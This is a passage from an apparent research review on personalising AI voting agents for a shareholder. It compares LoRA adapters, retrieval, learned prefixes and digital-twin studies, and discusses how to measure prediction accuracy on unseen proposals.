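A *context-trained model* also learns from many people, but its training examples include richer material about each person, such as opinions or interviews. It learns to infer a decision from that material. The decoders that Sorensen and colleagues trained on value profiles worked this way, as did the Mistral model that Zhao and colleagues trained to follow preferences stated earlier in a conversation. A context-trained model still needs the shareholder's record in its prompt.

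### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of weights. To process text, it repeatedly multiplies a list of numbers, x, by one of these matrices, W. In a model with about seven billion weights, W is often 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights. Changing all the model's weights for each person would mean storing a whole model per person.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

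W′ = W + BA.

Here A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B turns those eight into a correction to the usual result. Eight is the adapter's rank. A higher rank lets the adapter respond to more features of the input but adds more values to train.

A and B contain 32,768 values each, so the adapter has 65,536 values for this matrix, 1/256 as many as W. If the model has 32 layers and the builder adapts two matrices in each, the adapter has 64 such pairs, with about 4.2 million values that take up about 8 MB at 16 bits each.

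Suppose the shareholder voted against re-electing a bank's chair, and the base model gives "against" a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.3 bits. The training software adjusts A and B slightly to reduce the loss, then does the same for each of her other votes, going through the whole record several times. Since W never changes, one copy of the base model can serve everyone, with each person's adapter loaded when needed.

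Personal adapters need fairly little storage and computing time. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, calculate that a separate copy of their 11-billion-parameter model would take 45 GB per user, compared with 55 MB for a rank-8 adapter. They trained 37,560 adapters, and their experiments used just over 10,000 GPU-hours in total, or roughly 16 minutes per adapter.

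### Does a personal adapter work better than retrieval?

Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with per-user adapters on seven tasks, including the film tags and product ratings from Salemi's earlier study of retrieval. They trained each adapter only on its user's past items, for 50 passes. For retrieval, they put four past items in the prompt. Averaged over all the scores, adapters improved on the base model by 1.07%, retrieval by 14.92% and the two together by 15.98%.

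The retrieval figure depends partly on a model that picks the best search method for each input. With plain BM25, the same kind of average is about 8%, still far ahead of the adapters.

Two other studies were more favourable to adapters. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced OPPU, a method that gives each user an adapter, and tested it on the 100 most active users in each task. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested OPPU on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* The table shows results on three tasks. In the citation task, the model guesses which of two papers a researcher cited.

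| Base model and task | No personal information | Personal adapter | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FlanT5-XXL (Salemi and Zamani's study)** | | | |
| Citations, accuracy | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Film tags, accuracy | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 |
| **Llama-2-7B (the original OPPU study)** | | | |
| Citations, accuracy | 65.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
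| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| **Qwen3-8B (the 2026 retest)** | | | |
| Citations, accuracy | 51.8% | 55.6% | 44.1% |
| Film tags, accuracy | 37.5% | 42.5% | 38.1% |
| Product ratings, average error in stars | 0.516 | 0.347 | 0.615 |

On film tags, adapters added 0.1 points in one study, 12.2 in another and 5.0 in the third. The amount of data probably doesn't explain these differences. Tan and colleagues had about 56 past items per user for this task, while Salemi and Zamani had 87 on average, though a few very long histories raise that figure. A more likely reason is that Tan and colleagues first trained the base model on other users' examples, so each adapter only had to learn how its user differed from them. But the studies also used different models and training settings, so we can't tell from them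 which difference mattered.

Some of the favourable results are also small improvements measured on few examples. The product-rating test with Llama-2-7B covered only 112 reviews, and the adapters reduced the total error across them from 25 stars to 20. In the citation test, they raised the number of correct answers from 81 to 84 out of 123. The film-tag result is more reliable because it covers 3,302 predictions. In that test, four retrieved items did slightly better than the adapter, and using retrieval and the adapter together scored 64.5%, higher than either alone.

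In the Qwen3-8B retest, retrieval scored 44.1% on a question with two possible answers, worse than random guessing. The low score suggests a problem with how the model used the retrieved items in that test and makes the comparison less useful.

As with retrieved reviews, part of the adapters' large gain on product ratings with Qwen3-8B may come from learning how reviewers in general use stars. Testing each user with someone else's adapter would show how much of the gain is specific to the user.

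### What the training examples have to contain

Tan and colleagues also trained adapters on incomplete film records. Accuracy was 60.0% with both the film descriptions and the user's tags, 48.6% with only the descriptions, and 49.9% with only the tags. The last two results are hardly better than the 47.8% with no personal information. The adapter needed to learn which tag the user gave to which film.

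This is a problem for a shareholder whose record is mostly emails and newsletters. Training on them could teach an agent to write like her without teaching it how she votes. A builder would do better to turn her statements into examples that pair a proposal with her decision, which she could check before training.

The record should also contain only her own decisions. Salemi and Zamani found on five of their seven tasks that adapters helped more often when users had longer histories. This was not true of writing titles for a researcher's papers, many of which had several authors. In 17 of 18 cases where the adapter made the results worse, the user wasn't the main author of most papers in the record.

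### Using a pattern when there is no close precedent

An adapter's main advantage over retrieval should be that it learns from the whole record. A search for items similar to a proposal about board chairs missed the shareholder's remark that "nobody should mark their own homework" because the remark was about an auditor. An adapter trained on many such votes might respond to the pattern they share, people overseeing their own work, without finding any particular vote.

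Tan and colleagues tested this by limiting each user's history to the 100 items least similar to the new question. On citations, accuracy with one retrieved item fell to 62.6% from 65.9%, which was also the accuracy with no personal information, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. On research paper titles, the adapter lost some of its advantage but still did better than retrieval.

The result didn't hold for paraphrasing tweets in the user's style, where the adapter trained on dissimilar items did about as well as no personal information, and retrieval did better. The citation differences also amount to only a few answers out of 123. The test supports the idea that adapters can use distant precedents, but it is weak evidence that they can apply a principle from one kind of shareholder proposal to another.

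### Turning a profile into a learned prefix

Training an adapter for every new person takes time, and many people have too little data for it. Song and colleagues instead trained one small network on data from many users to convert a text profile into a vector (a list of numbers) that goes in front of the prompt. The language model's weights stay fixed, and so does the small network once trained, so adding a person only requires writing her profile and running it through the network.

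The software compares text the user wrote with the base model's own answer to the same prompt, and trains the network to make the user's text more likely relative to that answer. The network therefore learns how the user differs from the model's defaults. This target also makes sense for a voting agent, because the no-person baseline already includes everything the defaults get right.

The learned prefix did better than personal adapters on citations (58.4% against 55.6%) and slightly better on product ratings, but worse on film tags (39.2% against 42.5%). The builder can also multiply the user's vector by a number α to strengthen or weaken its effect. Running the agent with α = 0 would show how it votes without that vector.

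However, the vector comes from a summary of her record, so it can't restore an exception that the summary left out. She also can't read the vector to see what it contains. Song and colleagues also found that style instructions, such as to write in a sharply critical way, could weaken the personal character of text from existing methods. They tested this on writing, so their results don't show whether such instructions would change a vote.

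### One model for many voters

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested group-trained models on policy choices from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, or about 33 each. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. For example, one choice was between curbing tax evasion and expanding privatisation.

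Each training example gave the volunteer's characteristics, such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, along with the two policies and the volunteer's choice. The order of two options can affect a model's answer, so the researchers included both orders. They fine-tuned six models with LoRA on half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Llama-2 7B did best, matching 76.7% of choices, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 70.4%.

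These figures come from testing the model on new people, but it had trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies. It had none of the test participants' own choices, so two 26-year-old liberal men in Rio de Janeiro with master's degrees would get identical predictions even if they disagreed about every policy.

Gudiño-Rosero distinguishes between predicting the choices of new people and predicting more choices by people already in the data, and between familiar and new policies. The 76.7% is for new people choosing between familiar policies. A shareholder's agent has almost the opposite task, because it has information about one person and must vote on proposals that nobody in its data has considered.

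A model could also do well here by learning which policies are popular. The study mainly compares the models with the bundle rule, which always chooses the policies of the voter's own side. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 cases. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. They had therefore learned more than party loyalty, but they may have learned which policies are generally popular rather than how voters differ. Comparing them with a rule that always picks the policy the training group preferred would help show which.

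All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. Because liberals outnumbered conservatives in the sample, Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the imbalance in this dataset can't fully explain the difference. The base models may have learned more about the views of educated liberals from their original training text. Or the less predictable groups may have disagreed more among themselves, so a demographic description revealed less about any one member. In that case, information about a person's own choices would be particularly useful.

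The study also reports a test-retest reliability of 95.4%, but this measures how stable the whole sample's ranking of policies is, not how consistently each person chooses. Dividing 76.7% by it would therefore not give a normalised accuracy.

### Agents that write a person's critiques

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to representing individuals, using a context-trained model. Their 2025 paper, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used records of group discussions about British political questions. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions and an AI mediator drafted a statement intended to win broad agreement. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

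The agent had to write the critique from a prompt that contained the question, the person's opinion and the draft, and could include other information about the person. The researchers trained models on 5,484 critiques by 1,828 people, then tested them on 1,386 critiques by 462 other people, on new questions. But the agent was given the person's opinion on the exact question, which a shareholder's agent usually wouldn't have.

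One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Without fine-tuning, the larger model wrote a critique questioning whether the tax should exist. After fine-tuning, it wrote one that supported the tax but warned that rich people might leave if the tax was too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances well, omitting the participant's worry about a severe tax.

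Jarrett and colleagues scored the agents in three ways. They measured the probability each model gave to the critique the person had actually written, and had a much larger model compare the agent's critique with the real one. They also measured the effect on the outcome, by replacing the real critique with the agent's and having the mediator revise the draft again. If ω is the statement produced with the real critique and ω̃ the one produced with the agent's, the score depends on the difference between

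g(ω) and g(ω̃),

where g is a model's estimate of how strongly the person would agree with a statement. An agent can use quite different words from the person and still score well if the final statement is just as acceptable to her.

Fine-tuning improved scores on all three measures. Estimated agreement clearly fell when untrained agents' critiques replaced people's own, but fell little or not at all when the critiques came from fine-tuned agents.

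The outcome measure is lenient when only one person has an agent, because the mediator tended to ignore critiques that differed greatly from the others. It would be even more lenient for shareholder votes. If a proposal passes by 90% to 10%, an agent that votes against its owner's wishes doesn't change the result, so it still gets a perfect score. An evaluation of one person's agent also needs to check whether the agent votes as its owner wants.

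The agreement estimates and the comparisons also came from models. Jarrett and colleagues say human judgements are needed, and they intend the agents to simulate discussions, not to replace the people in them.

### Training on both sides of a conflict

A person can be cautious with her pension but take risks with a small investment. If her record mainly shows one of two conflicting preferences like these, fine-tuning may make her agent worse at representing the other.

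Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, studied this with pairs of opposing preferences, such as risk-taking and risk aversion. The prompt described a situation and stated one of the two preferences, and the model had to choose an option that fitted that preference. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with the two sides labelled A and B.

| Training | Accuracy when told to follow A | Accuracy when told to follow B |
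|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% |
| A only | 85.3% | 35.3% |
| B only | 33.7% | 85.6% |
| Both, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 74.2% |
| Both, paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% |

Training on A alone made the model much worse at following B, even when the prompt told it to. An agent fine-tuned on the shareholder's old votes could similarly keep voting the old way after she writes a new instruction. The effect varied by model and dataset. After training on A alone, Llama-3.1-8B improved on both A and B on one dataset, but on a second its accuracy on B fell from 58.0% to 32.0%.

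Paired fine-tuning uses the same situation twice, once with each preference, and adds the two losses:

L = λ₊ × loss when told to follow A + λ₋ × loss when told to follow B.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each part of the loss counts. A model that always chose the option that fits A would have a high loss on the second part, so the model has to learn to use the preference in the prompt.

Paired training beat ordinary fine-tuning on both sides by about 15 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only two for Llama-3.1-8B. On the second dataset, Llama scored the same with either method. The benefit of including both sides in the training data therefore seems more dependable than the benefit of pairing them.

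These preferences were labels, so the scores don't measure agreement with real people. Wang and colleagues propose adapting the trained model to one person by putting three items from her history in the prompt. They claim a 44.76% improvement in matching users' preferences, but they also report 44.76% as one model's accuracy, so it is unclear how much the three items help.

The idea could still help someone build a personal adapter. If the shareholder has voted only on takeovers that cut jobs, her record can't show whether a job guarantee matters to her. The builder could find out by showing her one of those takeovers again with a guarantee added and comparing her two votes.

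### What a small record can't teach

Forty yes-or-no votes contain at most 40 bits of information, while the adapter in the earlier example has 4.2 million values. Many settings of those values would reproduce all forty votes, including some that depend on coincidences. If the shareholder opposed three directors who all happened to work for banks, the adapter might learn to predict that she will oppose any director who works for a bank. This is called overfitting, and it occurs when the loss on past votes keeps falling while predictions for new ones stop improving or get worse.

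The usual remedy is to test the model on held-out decisions during training and stop when it no longer improves. Jarrett and colleagues did this, and their larger model performed best after 10 training steps of 128 examples each, or 1,280 critiques, which was less than a quarter of the training set. They used data from 462 other people to decide when to stop. If the shareholder's builder holds out ten of her forty votes, only thirty remain for training, and ten are too few to judge when to stop.

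Even without overfitting, a model may learn a decision too narrowly. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared what models could infer from new information in a prompt and after fine-tuning on it. The researchers built datasets from facts that weren't in the models' original training, so the models couldn't already know the answers. Models sometimes generalised surprisingly narrowly after fine-tuning, and could generalise better when they learned from the prompt.

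Suppose the shareholder opposed a supermarket merger because "they'll close half the stores". An adapter trained on that vote might predict that she would oppose other supermarket mergers, but not that she would oppose factory closures at a carmaker. With her comment in the prompt, the model could infer from her objection to store closures that she might oppose the factory closures too.

To fix this, the researchers had a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and added them to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation. When representing one person, the base model might write, "She would probably oppose closing a profitable factory." The person should check each inference before training, while she can still read and correct it.

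Fine-tuning can also make a model forget some of its general abilities. Wang and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After paired fine-tuning, scores changed by less than half a percentage point for the two Qwen models and fell by about 1.3 points for Llama. These changes are small, but the fall in accuracy on opposing preferences shows that a model can keep its general knowledge and still get worse at following instructions about a person.

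Tan and colleagues argue that adapters give people more ownership and privacy, because someone who holds her own adapter doesn't have to send her history to a central provider with every request. This advantage depends on where the adapter is trained, since a provider that trains it must first receive her history. Retrieval can also keep her history private if she runs an open model on her own computer.

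An adapter can also reveal some of the text used to train it. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* tried to extract training data from three fine-tuned models. Methods that train only a small set of weights posed less risk than standard fine-tuning, although some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation. The shareholder should therefore protect her adapter much as she would her emails.

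Finally, a personal adapter works only with the base model it was trained for. BA is a correction to one particular W, and a new model has different weights and often matrices of a different size. Some models are also unavailable for fine-tuning. Gudiño and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude 3 because the public could not yet fine-tune them. The shareholder can use her preference document with a new model the day it comes out, but a new adapter requires her original record, another round of training and another test against her votes.

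## How well do these representations predict decisions on unseen proposals?

Every proposal on the shareholder's next ballot is unseen, meaning she hasn't voted on it yet. One asking a cement maker for emissions figures may closely resemble proposals she has already voted on, while a foreign takeover may resemble none of them. Published accuracy figures come from tests that differ widely in how closely the unseen items resemble earlier ones.

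### What "unseen" can mean

Suppose her record contains a vote for an emissions report at an oil company. A later decision can differ from it in several ways.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the wording | The same company's ballot says "disclose greenhouse gases" instead of "report emissions" |
| The proposal, on a familiar subject | An emissions report at a cement maker |
| The subject | A report on a bank's political donations |
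| The kind of decision | How much return she would give up to own a cleaner fund |
| The date | The original proposal again, a year later |

Each row down to "kind of decision" is usually harder for the agent than the one above it. The date is a separate complication because she may have changed by the time a decision in any of the other rows comes up.

Most tests use new proposals on familiar subjects. This is true of the test of the Stanford students' agents, which matched 62% of votes, since the students had mostly discussed similar questions with Claude. It is also true of Ellis and Huang's lotteries. Deng and colleagues predicted purchases for new people and new products, but they claim only that their method transfers within purchase decisions, not to other subjects or formats. The Brazilian study by Gudiño and colleagues tested new people on the same policies.

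### What two-hour interviews predict

Park and colleagues tested the same simulations on survey questions and on games played for money, so their results show how accuracy changes as decisions become less like the record. On the General Social Survey (GSS), simulations prompted with only the interview matched 69.4% of participants' answers, and those prompted with only other survey answers matched 69.3%. Using both raised the match to 72.8%. That closed about 65% of the gap between simulations prompted with demographics (60.4%) and participants' own consistency when they retook the survey (79.5%).

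Normalised accuracy is 0.87 for the interview, 0.92 for the combined record and 0.76 for demographics. Lower figures from an earlier version, which used GPT-4o, are still cited. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), a study of digital twins built from a German household survey, gives them as 0.83, 0.86 and 0.74. The newer model is probably one reason for the rise, though the versions may differ in other ways.

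Participants had told the interviewer the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and for about four in ten they had said something from which the model could infer it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the GSS test therefore covers subjects familiar from the interview, even though Park and colleagues removed the questions that the interview had effectively asked. This may also be why deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered the match rate only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

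The economic games were a new kind of decision. Participants made choices that affected what they earned, such as how much money to share with someone else or contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulations had an error of 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, while participants' own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The two-hour interviews and long survey therefore didn't improve the predictions. The earlier version's normalised accuracy on the games, which Kinzinger and Hartmann quote as 0.66, doesn't show whether the interviews helped.

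The simulated players behaved more like people maximising their earnings than the real players did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The shareholder's agent could make a similar mistake if she says jobs come first but has never had to turn down an offer 40% above the market price.

Fine-tuning produced the best GSS result, 75.2%, but the test questions weren't new to the model, which had trained on other participants' answers to them. Without this training, it scored 69.0% using the same interviews and surveys. With the training but only demographics, it scored 62.2%, so the personal record also mattered. A shareholder's agent could get the same advantage only if other people had already voted on the proposal and shared both their votes and their records. On the games, fine-tuning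 lowered the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

### A test in which the full record barely helped

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, news and luxury goods, and compared their responses on 164 outcomes with those of their digital twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's answers to over 500 earlier questions.

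The accuracy score measured closeness, with partial credit for near misses as in the original Twin-2K-500 tests:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale).

Twins with the full record scored 0.748, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The full record's advantage over demographics was not statistically significant. Random answers scored 0.629, so the base model alone accounted for about 88% of the full-record twins' lead over random guessing. On a seven-point scale, the full record brought answers less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's own than no information did.

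The two studies used different measures, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 12-point gain over demographics on the GSS. If people's answers spread evenly over a seven-point scale, always answering 4 will match only 14% of them exactly but score 0.71 for closeness. An agent with no information about anyone can therefore start with a high closeness score, which leaves less room for personal information to improve it.

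The tasks also differed. The GSS questions cover backgrounds and attitudes that often came up in the interviews, while many of the 19 studies put people in new experimental situations. The economic games did this too, and the interviews didn't help there either. The two studies' findings are therefore more alike than their headline figures. In both, predictions based on demographics were little better than predictions made with no information about the person.

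Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, but ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best overall, scoring 0.752. Replacing the full record with a summary of about 13,000 characters made little difference. Because the full record added so little itself, this is only weak evidence that a summary keeps the useful information.

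They also found that tests using well-known material may be misleading. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had read about the classic experiment during training. An agent tested on last year's ballot might similarly know from news reports how most shareholders voted, which would raise its match rate for anyone who usually votes with the majority. Using only proposals published after the model's training would avoid this.

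### Why accuracy needs correlation and spread

An agent can score high on both closeness and match rate by giving everyone the same answer. Correlation shows whether it can tell people apart. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The average was 0.080 with no personal information, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full record. (The first figure isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) The 500 answers therefore helped to distinguish people, even though they hardly improved accuracy. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

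Votes can show the same difference. Suppose 90 of 100 shareholders support a proposal. If all 100 agents vote in favour, the match rate is 90%, but the agents misrepresent all ten opponents. Now suppose the agents vote against the proposal for ten shareholders, five of whom oppose it. The match rate is still 90%, because five supporters and five opponents get the wrong vote. The correlation, which researchers usually count as zero when every agent votes the same way, rises to 0.44.

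Correlation can also make an agent look better than it is. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that answer 3 and 5 rank the two people correctly but get both ratings wrong. An agent for a shareholder has to predict her actual vote, and she could be less keen on a proposal than her neighbour and still vote for it.

The correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. According to Peng and colleagues, the earlier version of the interview study calculated it across questions for each person, which gave a much higher figure. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that parents should love their children than that stealing is acceptable, so an agent can reproduce that order without knowing anything about the individual.

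The third thing to check is whether the predicted answers vary as much from person to person as real ones do. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closest to the answers of twins with only demographics (a distance of 0.132), followed by those of a model with no personal information (0.175) and those of the people they represented (0.252). Park and colleagues found a similar problem on the GSS, where the standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the participants' when the simulations used demographics and 87% when they used interviews and surveys. A wide spread alone is little evidence of accurate prediction, however, because random answers also vary widely.

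Matching the overall distribution of answers is even weaker evidence that agents can predict individual decisions. If 60 of 100 people support a policy and 60 of their agents do too, as few as 20 agents could match their own person. Jia and colleagues found that their Dutch personas reproduced the distribution of answers particularly well on subjects such as family, politics and religion. But when Peng and colleagues looked at individuals, correlations were lower on political questions than on others, which is discouraging for voting agents.

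### New results from household panels and personality tests

Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Of the 949 answers per person, 38 were demographic, 728 others could go into the prompt, and 183 were reserved for testing. They tested three open models on 500 people, scoring categorical answers by exact match and giving partial credit for answers on a scale.

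Their best accuracy was 78.8%. Their best correlation, from a different model, was 0.590, three times the correlation that Peng and colleagues reported. The table lists one of their simpler setups, which they also tested without personal information, beside the two American studies.

| Information about the person | GSS, match rate | 19 new studies, accuracy | 19 new studies, correlation | German panel, accuracy | German panel, correlation |
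|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 | 0.706 | 0.265 |
| Full record | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 | 0.762 | 0.504 |

In the German data, the full record raised accuracy by nearly 11 points over no information, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the panel's questions reveal more about each person. That is plausible, but the answers to the test questions were also easier to infer. The researchers split the questions at random, so most test questions were closely related to questions in the prompt. About two-thirds concerned migration, housing, employment or income, and many of these presumably asked for facts. Only about seven of the 183 came from the category of attitudes, values and personality. Someone's rent and job are a good guide to her income, but less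 so to how she would vote on a takeover.

Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how accurately the model answered them without personal information. Going from demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third and only 2.2 on the easiest. A test made up mostly of items on which everyone agrees will therefore greatly understate what a record contributes.

They also tried adding the most divisive questions first, which worked no better than adding questions in random order. This is mild evidence against building a preference document entirely from controversial questions. Relevance to the decision may matter more, but they didn't test that. Keeping the original questions and answers in the prompt gave average accuracy 0.8 to 7.2 points higher than using a written summary, depending on the model, although correlation barely changed. One summary lost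 the strength of a person's answer. Asked about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, she chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six answers, but the summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed.

The clearest example of a misleadingly low average error comes from personality questionnaires. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item questionnaire as each person would. They then compared the resulting scores for five traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5, with the person's own scores.

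For openness to new experiences, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for a score drawn at random from a large reference population. But its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest real scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Half of the 125 people scored 4.25 or higher, so GPT-4 probably did well on average by giving nearly everyone a high score. Two small models that were given no posts to read did slightly better, with an error of 0.47.

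The random draw is also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing a random person's score gives an average error about 41% larger than always guessing the mean. Di Cursi and colleagues included the mean as another baseline and concluded that the posts helped only for some traits and models. Longer samples of someone's writing didn't reliably reduce the error. The study used GPT-4 and other old models, but checking the error separately for people with unusual scores would be just as useful with a current model.

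The equivalent check for a voting agent is to score it on the votes where the shareholder departs from the majority. Accuracy is also worth comparing across groups of people, because Peng and colleagues found it was lower for those with less education, lower incomes or views far from the political centre. On the GSS, richer records narrowed the accuracy gap between ideological groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, about the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap by religious attendance grew slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.9.

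These studies don't show how well an agent would predict a person's decisions a year later. Kinzinger and Hartmann used only the panel's 2023 wave. Jia and colleagues predicted later answers from earlier ones, and their best match rate on the recurring questions was about 54%. But the topics changed as well as the date, so it is hard to tell which made prediction difficult. A one-year test should also compare the agent's accuracy with people's own consistency over a year. The 79.5% consistency on the GSS was measured over only two weeks, and Park and colleagues expect people to be less consistent over longer periods.

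### Does the agent learn the value or a coincidence?

To predict decisions on a new subject, an agent has to work out which features of past decisions mattered. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with invented users who choose between AI assistants.

In the examples, a value always appears together with a surface feature. One user might repeatedly choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that puts fairness first and writes informally. Call the values v₁ and v₂ and the writing styles s₁ and s₂. Every example then has the form

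(v₁, s₁) preferred to (v₂, s₂).

The test swaps the styles, so the choice is between

(v₁, s₂) and (v₂, s₁).

A model that predicts (v₁, s₂), the harmless but informal assistant, has based its prediction on the value rather than the style, and one that predicts (v₂, s₁) has done the reverse.

The nine models followed the underlying value in 30% of cases on average, and all scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made no difference. Explicitly telling them to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The larger models did slightly worse than the smaller ones. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the 30% average may not apply to current models.

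Following the surface feature isn't necessarily a mistake, as Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge. The examples fit both explanations equally well, and since the users are invented, nobody can ask them what they would have chosen. Some people do care about writing style. When the researchers told volunteers which value a user preferred, the volunteers expected the user to choose accordingly 91% of the time. But in those choices, the value didn't conflict with a style that the user had always picked before. Values and surface features also rarely coincide perfectly in real records.

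A proposal's content and its sponsor can still coincide often enough to mislead an agent. Suppose every proposal the shareholder has supported protected jobs and came from a pension fund, while every one she opposed raised dividends and came from a hedge fund. If a hedge fund then proposes to protect jobs, an agent that has learned to judge by sponsor will vote against it. Even one vote of hers on a proposal that breaks this pattern would help correct the agent, whereas forty more that fit it would not.

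When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values the options expressed, the models matched options to values with high accuracy. The models' main difficulty seems to have been inferring a value from choices. This supports stating the reasons for past votes in a person's preference document if the agent will have to vote on new subjects, although the benchmark didn't test such documents on real people.

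### How many votes a test needs

It takes many more votes to test one person's agent than most people would expect. Seven matches out of ten sounds like a match rate of 70%, but it is compatible with true rates from about 35% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). For larger tests, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the match rate and n the number of votes. Getting within 5 points of a true rate near 70% therefore takes

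n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 320 votes.

The shareholder's forty ballot items would give a margin of about 14 points either way.

Even these figures assume that the agent's result on one vote is independent of its results on the others. An agent that misunderstands her view of emissions might get ten emissions proposals wrong in a row. Suppose the 320 votes consist of 32 groups of ten similar proposals, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The test then gives only as much information as about 114 independent votes, and the margin of error grows to about 8 points. Collecting ten votes from each of 32 people can estimate the average match rate of their agents, but ten votes are too few to show whether any one agent works.

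Showing that the agent beats the no-person baseline is even harder. Suppose the agent matches 70% of her votes, the baseline matches 65%, and the two disagree on a quarter of all proposals. The agent is then right in 60% of the disagreements. To have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage, a tester needs about 195 disagreements, which means about 780 proposals.

She wouldn't have to vote on all 780 proposals, however, because her answer can't affect the difference between the agent and the baseline when they agree. The builder could run both on all 780 and ask her only about the 195 or so where they disagree. This would show whether her information improves the agent's votes, but it wouldn't measure the agent's overall match rate.

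No study yet seems to have compared a preference document, retrieval and fine-tuning on the same people's decisions about unseen political proposals. Jia and colleagues tested profiles with and without retrieval, but no fine-tuned model. Park and colleagues' main comparisons include full transcripts and fine-tuning but not retrieval, and the fine-tuned model had trained on the test questions. Peng and colleagues tested full records, summaries and a fine-tuned model on a broad mix of psychological and consumer questions. Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with personal adapters on tasks such as tagging films, as did Tan and colleagues.

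Such a study would need about 2,200 votes, or 55 people voting on forty proposals each. This assumes that the two methods differ by three points, as written instructions and past choices did with lotteries, and that they disagree on a quarter of votes. The study would need somewhat more people if an agent that gets one of a person's votes wrong is likely to get others wrong too.

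## Does the agent keep to the person's preferences when proposals are reworded or others argue back?

Most tests of voting agents present each proposal once, in one wording, with nobody arguing for the other side. An agent that matches its owner's votes in these tests may still vote differently if someone rewrites the proposal or another agent offers it a deal.

### Changing the words

Hall's ISS agent agreed with that advisory firm on over 90% of 35 proposals, but the rate moved noticeably when the emphasis of its instructions changed, for example from "long-term shareholder value" to "stakeholder accountability". Free Systems doesn't give the rates under the other wordings. Each changed vote moves the rate by 2.9 points, so two or three would be enough for a noticeable shift.

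These phrases mean different things, and an agent should respond to the difference. But a shareholder might write either one without realising that it commits her to anything. Instructions about the agent's role can have a similar effect. In one case in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), the voter's profile stayed the same, but the vote changed when the model switched from acting as a delegate, who follows the voter's wishes, to acting as a trustee, who looks after her long-term interests.

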